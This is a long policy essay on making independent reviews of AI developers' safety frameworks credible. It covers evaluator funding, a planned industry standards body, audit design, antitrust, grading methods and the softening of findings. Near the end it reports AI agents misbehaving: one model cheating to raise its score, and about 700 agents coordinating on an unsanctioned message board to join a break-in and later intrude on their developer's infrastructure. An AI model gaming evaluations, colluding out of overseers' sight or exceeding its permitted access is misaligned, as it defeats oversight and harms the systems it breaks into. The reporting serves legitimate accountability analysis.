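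The main weakness of independent evaluators is that they need developers to invite them back. Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on access for its research, its reputation and its appeal to donors. This matters even if a developer makes no threats, because the developer may invite someone else after an evaluator publishes a harsh report.

In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security and agreed to permit some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed and that nobody had explained how signatories would enforce the commitments. A promise to permit "some" testing also lets each company choose who does it.

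Government institutes don't need developers' money or goodwill to survive. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are particularly well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff, a mandate to work internationally and the power to bring companies together. The paper compares three groupings: countries that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, the United States and China with some of those countries, and a group open to the whole world. A smaller group would probably agree sooner, but its standards wouldn't cover developers in other countries.

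Two events have since tested this argument, the first of which concerns expertise. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already tests frontier models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt it has the technical expertise or money to examine increasingly complex ones. These people have an interest in a private alternative, so their doubts aren't neutral evidence. Still, a government that wanted its institute to review frameworks as well as test models would have to pay for more staff.

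Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before its release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a digest by a London law firm, describes this as a first for a major model, after two years in which most large developers had voluntarily given governments such access. The institute could not require Anthropic to submit the model. A parliamentary committee had called that same month for the institute to be given a basis in statute. This could make its standing more secure, but it could require access only if the statute included that right.

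Government reviewers are also only as independent as their government allows. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and Fladgate reports that President Trump has dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax". An official there could be free of pressure from OpenAI and still hesitate to publish a finding that would embarrass the White House.

The best arrangement probably splits the work. An institution that developers don't control could set the benchmark and choose the reviewers. Independent evaluators could examine the evidence, with help from former developer staff who know where problems tend to go unnoticed. Government institutes could handle tests that require classified knowledge, such as those on nuclear or biological weapons. Rivals could test models once they are on sale, when developers have little left to keep secret. Three developers now plan to create an institution that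 would set the benchmark and choose the reviewers, but they would largely control it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which they intend to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Most of the public information about its functions and leaders comes from that article and from outlets that summarised it. As of December 2026, none of the three companies seems to have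 announced a launch.

The fullest summary is 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It lists four functions:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what developers must do to meet the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
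- certifying auditors and audit organisations.

The third function matters most for a review of safety frameworks, because it could give reviewers the same benchmark for every developer. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how the authority and CAISI would divide that work.

Its members discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The candidates included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. The companies had not approached everyone on the list, and some candidates may no longer be under consideration.

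A chief executive who had served either president would help the authority deal with Washington. The candidates for scientific adviser know far more about frontier AI, but both have ties that would need managing. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside. If she advised the authority while it certified auditors, it could certify her own organisation. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would be helping to set standards for a company he is formally connected to. These ties need not disqualify either candidate, since almost everyone with this expertise has worked with a developer, but the authority would need rules on when advisers must recuse themselves.

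*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies based their plan on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body, funded by its members, that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong. The SEC, a government agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The proposed authority would also be private, but the plan lacks two of the things that make FINRA effective. The authority would have no government supervision, and its founders have not set out any enforcement powers.

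The three founding companies wanted federal oversight before they settled on this design. In July, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had proposed a body backed by the US government. Stan reports that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 writes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

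The first round of assessments would not include Meta or many developers of open-source models. They could come under the authority's standards later if their models became capable enough, but the authority would set that threshold. Meta doesn't appear to want to take part. Zuckerberg has argued that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products and that developers already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

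Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord in September. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) reports that signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The United States could therefore end up with two industry groups writing standards, one with six companies and a connection to the White House, and another with three companies and a permanent staff. A developer that disliked one group's rules could say it followed the other's.

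### What decides whether a reviewer is independent

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays a reviewer comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants and compare the results, which they published in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

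Researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups and followed them for two years. One group went on hiring and paying auditors as before. For the other group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would let the plant pass. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the difference didn't come only from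 honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. The plants also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements. Air pollution is also easier to measure twice than the quality of a safety framework. A rough equivalent for AI would be for a second team to check a random sample of findings against the same records and see whether it reached the same conclusions.

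Even so, the result should worry anyone relying on the audits AI developers are now arranging. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Each company would choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. These auditors may well be honest, and AI companies get more public attention than dye factories. But if an auditor reported no problems, readers couldn't tell whether the report was honest.

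Developers could use most of the Gujarat design without any new law. They could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the review body could draw reviewers by lot from a list of qualified teams. A developer could object to a team for a specific reason, such as that a reviewer was about to join a competitor, but it couldn't keep rejecting teams until it got one it liked. The team would be paid the same fee whatever it found.

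Choosing reviewers by lot works less well when few teams are qualified, and perhaps only a handful of organisations could review a frontier developer today. The same shortage makes it difficult to rotate reviewers, which means replacing them after a fixed period so that they don't grow too close to the people they assess. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, and EU law generally requires such a company to change its audit firm after ten. Five years would be far too long for AI, because a team could see many generations of models. But a team that left after six months might have only just learned how to read the company's logs. Replacing a third of the team each year would keep some of that knowledge.

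A cooling-off period restricts where reviewers can work before or after a review. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked for the firm on the company's audit within the previous year. AI reviewers have a stronger incentive than auditors to go easy on a company they hope to work for, because developers can pay several times what a non-profit or a government institute can. A one-year ban would reduce this incentive, but it might also put off some of the best candidates, so the review body might have to pay reviewers more or cover part of their salary during the ban.

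Votes matter because a board can refuse to issue a finding even if the review team is honest. Suppose the three founding companies each had one seat on the standards authority's board, and publishing a rating required a majority. If OpenAI voted against a bad rating of its own framework, both Google and Anthropic would have to vote for it. Either could block it and expect OpenAI to return the favour when its own framework was reviewed. If the board also had six outside members, the three companies could not block a rating by themselves. A board that set the standards and the budget but had no say over individual findings would be safer still.

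The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, gives outsiders much less power than FINRA does. On FINRA's board, members who represent the public outnumber those from the industry, while representatives of its member companies make up the Forum's operating board. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, a global advisory board of outside leaders will also inform its work. Advisers can warn a board that it is making a mistake, but they can't outvote it.

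Seats for outsiders only help if the companies don't pick people who will agree with them. Universities, insurers, national institutes and groups representing the public could each nominate a member, for fixed terms that the companies couldn't cut short. These members would also need their own staff, because an outsider who sees only the papers that a company's employees prepared will have trouble objecting to anything in them.

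### Antitrust and the advantage of incumbents

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors often write technical standards together, and a common method for testing biological risk would probably be lawful if it were open to everyone. An agreement to delay any model that failed the test would be riskier, since companies that jointly hold back products can look like a cartel. A group that punished a badly rated member, for example by refusing to sell it computing power, could be accused of a boycott. Antitrust law also limited how strictly the chemical industry could enforce its code.

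The companies have responded by asking for an antitrust exemption limited to safety. In his September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic requested a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. According to Fladgate, he warned that people could see this as "moat digging", in which leading companies make it harder for others to catch up.

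Both sides have a point. If a careful developer loses customers whenever it delays a dangerous model, only a joint delay may last, but the law makes joint delays risky. An agreement to delay would also let three large companies slow down without fear of losing ground to each other. A waiver could address both concerns by covering shared tests and the exchange of findings about risks, but not prices, customers or ordinary release dates. Agreements to delay a release would be the hardest part to define.

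Government supervision would also help against antitrust suits. Courts have sometimes barred such suits over conduct that the SEC supervises, reasoning that a public agency is already protecting competition. If the founders of the standards authority went ahead without a supervisor, they could not make this argument, as FINRA can.

An American dispute over electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building, supports the concern that incumbents would write rules to suit themselves. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association considered a proposal to permit plastic conduit in its electrical code. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Many states and cities adopted the code as law, so the vote kept a rival product out of much of the market. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988),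 the Supreme Court ruled that the producers' campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

A safety standard for AI could do something similar without any such scheme. Suppose the standards authority required developers to monitor how customers use a powerful model and cut off anyone who misuses it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply because customers mostly reach their leading models through the companies' own servers. A developer that lets people download its model could not, because it can't see what they do with it. The rule might still be justified, since a model that nobody can switch off may be more dangerous. But the people who wrote it would gain from it commercially. According to 李, some people in the industry already fear that the authority could become a barrier for open-source developers.

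The companies can reply that they asked for government oversight and went ahead alone only when they couldn't get it, which companies that wanted only control would not have done. They can also say that standards for the most capable models would not affect smaller developers. The second reply is weaker, because the authority would decide which models count as frontier models. It could define the term to include a growing competitor's models or to exclude a product that one of its founders would rather not have covered.

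Standards can also be too weak, and the founders would have as much reason to make them easy for themselves as to make them hard for others. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to answer public worry. A useful test of the authority's first standards will be whether any founder has to change its practices to meet them. A government panel in California concluded in November that the state should set the baseline instead of the companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state is also preparing a registry of auditors with rules on their independence.

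## Turning judgements into ratings

Reviewers have to make several decisions to turn their notes on a safety framework into a grade. Those decisions can change a developer's ranking even if its practices stay the same.

### From notes to a grade

Suppose reviewers agree that a developer's rule on halting development is clear about when a halt begins but vague about when it ends. To score the rule, they need a scale. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used seven levels for most of their criteria: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. They put the levels closer together at the ends because it takes more precision to tell a bare mention of a practice from no mention.

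Each level needs an anchor, a description of what earns it. On this scale, a framework with "important gaps" gets 50% and one with "minor gaps" gets 75%. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about the halt rule and still rate the framework 25 points apart, because one considers the vague ending an important gap and the other considers it a minor one.

A more specific anchor would help, such as 50% for naming the conditions that start a halt and 75% for also naming the conditions that end it. Reviewers would then mostly have to agree on what the text contains. However, developers would also know exactly which sentence to add. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a framework includes a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a developer can earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

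*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grades from A to F for seven criteria. The grade definitions combine how fully a framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the developer's effort matches the stakes. These considerations can conflict, for instance when a developer meets a criterion fully with little effort. Alaga et al. also warn that reviewers may struggle to tell the middle grades apart, and most frameworks are likely to fall in that range.

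Reviewers should score separately before they discuss their scores, because the first number people hear tends to influence their own. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, instead had one researcher score most of the criteria and another score governance, and then two more reviewed all the scores until "disagreements were minimal". This probably made the scores more consistent between companies, but it doesn't show how much the researchers would have disagreed if each had scored every criterion independently.

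Reviewers can settle disagreements through a Delphi study, one of the options Alaga and colleagues recommend. They score separately, read anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and revise their scores. This helps when a reviewer has missed a paragraph of the framework. But reviewers may also move towards the most prominent participant's view, so the review body should keep the scores from before the workshop and publish how widely they varied. It should also report any disagreement that remains after the workshop.

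The last step before publication is to state how confident the reviewers are in the grade. A useful statement might be "C, with reviewers ranging from D to B, based mostly on the company's own evidence". Readers would rightly trust this grade less than a C that every reviewer gave after reading internal records.

### Choosing a format

| Format | What a reader learns | How a developer can game it |
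|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the developer cleared the bar, but not by how much | Do just enough to pass; lobby for a lower bar |
| Tiers | Roughly how good the developer is | Work only on the criterion that separates two tiers |
| Letter grades | Roughly how good it is, on a familiar scale | Collect easy marks to cross a grade boundary |
| Percentages | Small differences and changes, including meaningless ones | Add cheap promises wherever they earn points |
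| Narrative without a grade | The reasons and their limits, but no quick comparison | Negotiate the wording; quote the kindest sentence |

A pass-or-fail rating suits questions of fact, such as whether a test finished before a release. It works less well for judging whether a framework is adequate, since frameworks can be weak or strong in many ways. It also creates a lot of pressure to land on the passing side of a single threshold, as the false pollution readings in Gujarat showed.

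Different reviewers use the same letter grade to mean different things. For Alaga and colleagues, a C means that the developer's effort is "just short of" what the stakes require, which is fairly high praise. Percentages have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues gave the best framework only about a third of the available marks, partly because they used standards from industries with decades of practice. Readers used to school exams might conclude that every developer failed, but the reviewers set no pass mark.

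Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because it loses too much detail, but they expect readers to combine the separate grades anyway, probably giving each the same weight. The best format for rating adequacy is therefore probably a few tiers for each area, with a paragraph of reasons and a published rule for combining the ratings. INPO can give a number alone because the chief executives who hear it already know a lot about nuclear plants.

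### The AI Safety Index

The best-known ratings of AI developers come from the Future of Life Institute, which published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. The index is a real example of most of the steps above, though it isn't peer review, because the developers did not agree to its standards or choose its reviewers.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine developers, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence included company documents, research papers, news reports, safety test results and survey answers. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the developers. It included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute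 in Beijing.

Panel members graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They shared a grading scale but could decide which indicators mattered most within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, adding 0.3 for a plus and subtracting 0.3 for a minus), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

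The table compares the results with scores from the two 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, the summer edition and the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Safety frameworks grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
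| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F | F |

The top three companies have kept the same order in all three editions. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in 2026, although its score fell by only 0.03. Google DeepMind kept its C even though its score fell by more than twice as much. The published grades are consistent with rounding down, so that a score of 2.31 earns a C+ but 2.28 earns only a C. The institute printed OpenAI's grade as C in the scorecard and C+ in the text below it, while Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C.

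DeepSeek's score nearly tripled within months and then fell by more than half. The scores can't show how much of this, if any, came from changes in DeepSeek's conduct, because the index itself changed. The institute raised the number of indicators from 33 to 37 over the year, adding one on serious incidents and one on military use in the latest edition. Two of the six reviewers from summer 2025 were no longer on the panel a year later.

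Someone who sees only an average grade can miss that a developer has weakened a commitment and may think its commitments have become stronger. Anthropic's safety frameworks grade rose from C+ to B− after it weakened its commitment to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel also credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework and with plans for outside reviews.

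### What the panel could not see

The institute could not check most of what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were true. It had almost no information on how much companies spend to stop people stealing their models. It also struggled to distinguish developers that do little about safety from those that publish little. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F for governance. Some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate in how these companies treat whistleblowers, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

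The grades also reveal little about any particular model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The safety company Gray Swan tests models directly, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that a company-wide grade could not express. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to get a better score in 62.8% of cases, one of the highest rates, but two of Google's newer models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed.

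The institute sent companies a 35-question survey in April to try to fill some of the gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also reports five participants in the winter edition, so the number had not grown.

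Completing the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. This is a reasonable incentive, but it means the rating partly measures cooperation with the rater. Another indicator is support for a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could oppose that policy and still have an excellent safety framework.

An honest answer can also hurt a company. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of a model, and it admitted that some testing finished only after broad internal use had begun. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks earlier. The recommendation was fair, but other developers may do the same thing and avoid criticism by not disclosing it. A review body can reduce this problem by treating a missing answer at least as severely as a bad one.

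### How weights decide the order

Suppose reviewers score two developers from 0 to 100 on testing, safeguards and oversight.

| | Testing | Safeguards | Oversight | Equal weights | Weights of 20%, 50% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 70 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 33 |
| Developer B | 30 | 50 | 30 | 36.7 | 40 |

Developer A scores higher than B when all criteria have equal weight, because its testing is excellent. If safeguards count for half the total, B scores higher, even though the reviewers' judgements of both developers are unchanged.

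The gap between the two shows exactly when the order changes. If w₁ is the weight on testing, w₂ the weight on safeguards and w₃ the weight on oversight, then:

A's lead = (70 − 30)w₁ + (20 − 50)w₂ + (30 − 30)w₃ = 40w₁ − 30w₂

Developer A therefore ranks first whenever the weight on testing is more than three-quarters of the weight on safeguards. The developers scored the same on oversight, so its weight doesn't affect their ranking.

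Suppose the review body also requires at least 25 in every area. Whatever the weights, A fails because it scored 20 on safeguards, and B passes. If the minimum were 20, both would pass and the weights would decide the order again. At 35, both would fail. The choice of minimum can matter as much as the weights, and the review body should set both before it sees any scores.

A minimum makes sense when strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Good tests may show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but they don't stop anyone from using the model that way. Similarly, Alaga and colleagues would not consider a framework praiseworthy if it got an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else.

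They suggest multiplying the category scores as one alternative to averaging them. With equal weights, A would get 70 × 20 × 30 = 42,000 and B would get 30 × 50 × 30 = 45,000. Taking cube roots to return to the original scale gives 34.8 for A and 35.6 for B. B scores slightly higher because multiplication penalises A's low safeguards score more than averaging does, though without the sudden drop that comes with using the minimum score.

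The AI Safety Index gives its six domains equal weight and sets no minimum grade for any of them. If it had required at least a D in every domain in 2026, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have passed. A minimum of C− would have failed all nine developers, since none got more than a D+ for existential safety. Failing them all might be an accurate verdict on the industry, but it wouldn't help a reader choose between developers.

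If a rating is a simple average, a developer has reason to improve wherever points are easiest to gain, which may mean publishing more documents. A minimum score gives it reason to work on its worst area. But a developer one point below the cutoff would argue hard for that point, so the review body should ask a second team to check any score close to the cutoff.

### How closely reviewers need to agree

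Agreement can look impressive when most answers are the same. Suppose two reviewers check whether a developer kept 200 commitments. Each decides that it kept 180 and broke 20. They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. But if they had each picked their 20 failures at random, they would have agreed on about 164. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the reviewers achieved:

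κ = (170 − 164) / (200 − 164) = 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, the two reviewers agreed on only five broken commitments. Even with 85% agreement overall, readers shouldn't rely on either list of failures until the reviewers have found out why they disagree.

For grades, what matters is whether the gap between two developers is large compared with the disagreement among reviewers. Suppose seven reviewers each grade both developers. The review body can work out the gap that each reviewer sees and then the standard deviation (s) of those seven gaps, which measures how much they vary. As a rough rule, the average gap should be larger than:

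2.45 × s / √7

If s is half a grade point, the average gap has to be more than 0.46. In the 2026 index, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 and OpenAI led Google DeepMind by 0.27, so neither lead would be large enough. If s were a quarter of a point, the threshold would be 0.23 and both leads would exceed it. The rule is approximate, since the panel isn't a random sample of experts and its members graded different domains.

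Nobody outside the institute can do this calculation with the real figures, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. That may be reasonable, since a reviewer who might want to work with a developer could hesitate to give it an F in public. But the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone. Until it does, the index is safer to read as groups of developers than as a ranking from first to ninth. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is almost certainly meaningless, though the gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta probably reflects a real difference.

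Comparing separate groups of raters also helps. Stelling and colleagues put Meta's framework one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind's. The Future of Life Institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators for the same domain and put Google DeepMind ahead. This reversal is a good reason not to make much of a one-point difference, although it isn't a clean test because both companies updated their frameworks between the two assessments.

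Reviewers can also agree because they started with the same opinions. One panel member, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the results. He may well be right, but a panel that shared his view would give low grades with little disagreement, and one that thought the risks were exaggerated might agree just as closely on high grades. Shared opinions affect the level of the grades more than how the developers rank.

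### Separate ratings for adequacy and compliance

A combined rating can make opposite problems look identical. Suppose one developer scores 90 for adequacy and 30 for compliance, and another scores 30 and 90. Both average 60, but the first needs to change its conduct, while the second needs to write better rules.

Adequacy and compliance should therefore have separate ratings, much like the two sets FATF gives each country. Separate ratings also help when reviewers have the framework's text but not the internal records. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks at face value, although they note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising to share test results. If reviewers can't get the records, they should publish the adequacy rating and mark compliance as "not assessed" instead of guessing.

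The drawback is that developers will advertise whichever rating is better. The review body could require anyone who quotes one rating to quote the other beside it. It could also reserve its top overall grade for developers with high ratings on both, which would work like the minimum score above.

### When a rating should expire

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index of model capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Both models came out after the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence in June. Its risk assessment grades cover how developers tested their leading models at the time, so the grades were already out of date for two of the top three companies.

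Each part of a rating should have its own expiry rule. A grade for how a developer tested a model should apply only to that model. A compliance rating should name the months it covers and stay on record. A governance rating might last a year, or until there is a serious incident or a change in who can stop a release.

An adequacy rating should last until the developer changes the relevant part of its framework. Stelling and colleagues rescored the affected criteria when companies updated their frameworks during the study, and checked that the other companies' scores were still consistent. The third version of Anthropic's policy appeared after they had finished, so their score for Anthropic applies to rules the company has since replaced.

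When a developer revises its framework, rescoring only the changed passages would take much less work than repeating the whole review. The old rating should stay public, marked as applying to an earlier version, until reviewers have rated the new one. If any revision cancelled a rating, a developer could get rid of a bad one by changing a few words.

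## How findings get softened, and what readers can still infer

Expiry rules protect readers from outdated ratings, but not from ratings that were too lenient when published. A softened evaluation is a published finding milder than the reviewers' own judgement. The company may have pressed for the milder version, or the reviewers may have chosen it because they hoped to be invited back. Readers usually can't tell whether a finding was softened, or why.

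### Where a finding can weaken

A company under review can influence the result at almost every stage, often for a respectable reason.

| Stage | Legitimate reason for a limit or change | How the finding can weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Reviewers can't examine everything in a few weeks | The company leaves out the months or questions where it expects trouble |
| Evidence | Some records expose customers or the design of a model | Reviewers see a favourable selection, or get too little time to study it |
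| Comments on the draft | The reviewers got a fact wrong | The company argues about the conclusion as well as the facts |
| Redaction | A passage reveals a trade secret or a security flaw | The conclusion stays but the evidence for it disappears |
| Wording | A sentence is unclear or unfair | A "serious gap" becomes an "opportunity to improve" |
| Reviewers' restraint | Reviewers should be cautious when they aren't sure | They tone down a finding they are sure of, to protect future access |

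Limits on scope and evidence are easy to miss because every sentence in the final text can still be true. NPR reported that before OpenAI released Astra, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model. Independent evaluations often need at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four business days. A four-day test will tend to find fewer problems than a 20-day one, whoever runs it. Readers can take the short testing time into account only because SecureBio disclosed it.

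Changes to a draft are easier to judge if reviewers record the reason for each one. A correction comes with evidence that the draft got a fact wrong. A redaction to protect a secret removes a detail but leaves the conclusion unchanged, and readers can still learn that something is missing. Dilution makes the finding milder without any new evidence. A reviewer who is unsure about a requested change can ask whether they would accept the same kind of argument if it made the company look worse.

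A company has little reason to point out errors that favour it, so even honest corrections will mostly improve its image. Readers therefore can't tell whether findings were softened just by counting the changes that helped the company.

### Softening at the EU and the World Bank

In 2001, EU governments submitted their first national plans against poverty and social exclusion under the open method. The European Commission's draft of the joint report, published that October, grouped the member states by the quality of their plans. Governments objected, and in December ministers adopted a version without the groupings.

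The governments had a reasonable objection, because the Commission was grading their plans before the EU had settled on common indicators of poverty, which it did only that same December. But instead of asking for better criteria, they got rid of the comparison. Readers could still form their own view from the fifteen national descriptions, though few voters would do so.

A few weeks later, finance ministers faced a similar choice over budgets. On 30 January 2002, the Commission recommended that they issue formal early warnings to Germany and Portugal, whose deficits seemed to be approaching the EU's limit of 3% of national output. Both countries had elections that year. On 12 February, the ministers closed the matter without voting on the warnings, after the two governments promised to stay below the limit.

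The promises didn't hold. Revised figures showed that Portugal's deficit had already passed 4% in 2001, and Germany exceeded the limit in 2002. The Council formally found an excessive deficit in Portugal that November and in Germany the following January. Warnings in February might not have prevented either one. Still, anyone reassured by the ministers' decision would have been wrong about both countries, and in Portugal's case the Commission was also working from figures that were too favourable.

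The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company. China came 78th in the 2018 edition, the same as the year before. The Bank later found that correct data would have put it 85th. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the Bank, reported in 2021 that staff had changed China's data under pressure from senior leaders while the Bank was seeking more capital from its members, including China. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, disputed the firm's account of her role. The Bank paused the report in August 2020 and ended it a year later.

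The EU cases came to light immediately because the Commission had published its view before the ministers weakened it, so anyone could compare the two versions. At the World Bank, staff changed the data before outsiders saw anything, and nearly three years passed before the Bank stopped publication. When an AI developer comments on a private draft, the situation is more like the World Bank case than the EU ones.

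### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and published their report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It also explains in unusual detail what OpenAI could change in the text and why the investigators wrote it as they did.

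OpenAI had planned for two days on site. For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this evidence, OpenAI invited them back and eventually shared 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The additional evidence made their findings stronger.

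The scope was narrower because OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier incidents in training, agents later breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. Readers can therefore learn a lot about what the agents did, but little about whether OpenAI responded well, which is what a compliance reviewer would most want to know.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. They also noted where OpenAI had removed details of how one of the models was trained and used. They stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important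 to their conclusions.

Some changes were plainly corrections. For example, the investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of one of the agents' projects, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The paraphrases protected what OpenAI regarded as intellectual property while keeping most of the meaning. But Wijk and colleagues also edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after OpenAI's feedback. Edits for clarity are usually harmless, but edits to emphasis and tone can change how serious an incident seems without changing any facts, and outsiders can't compare the drafts.

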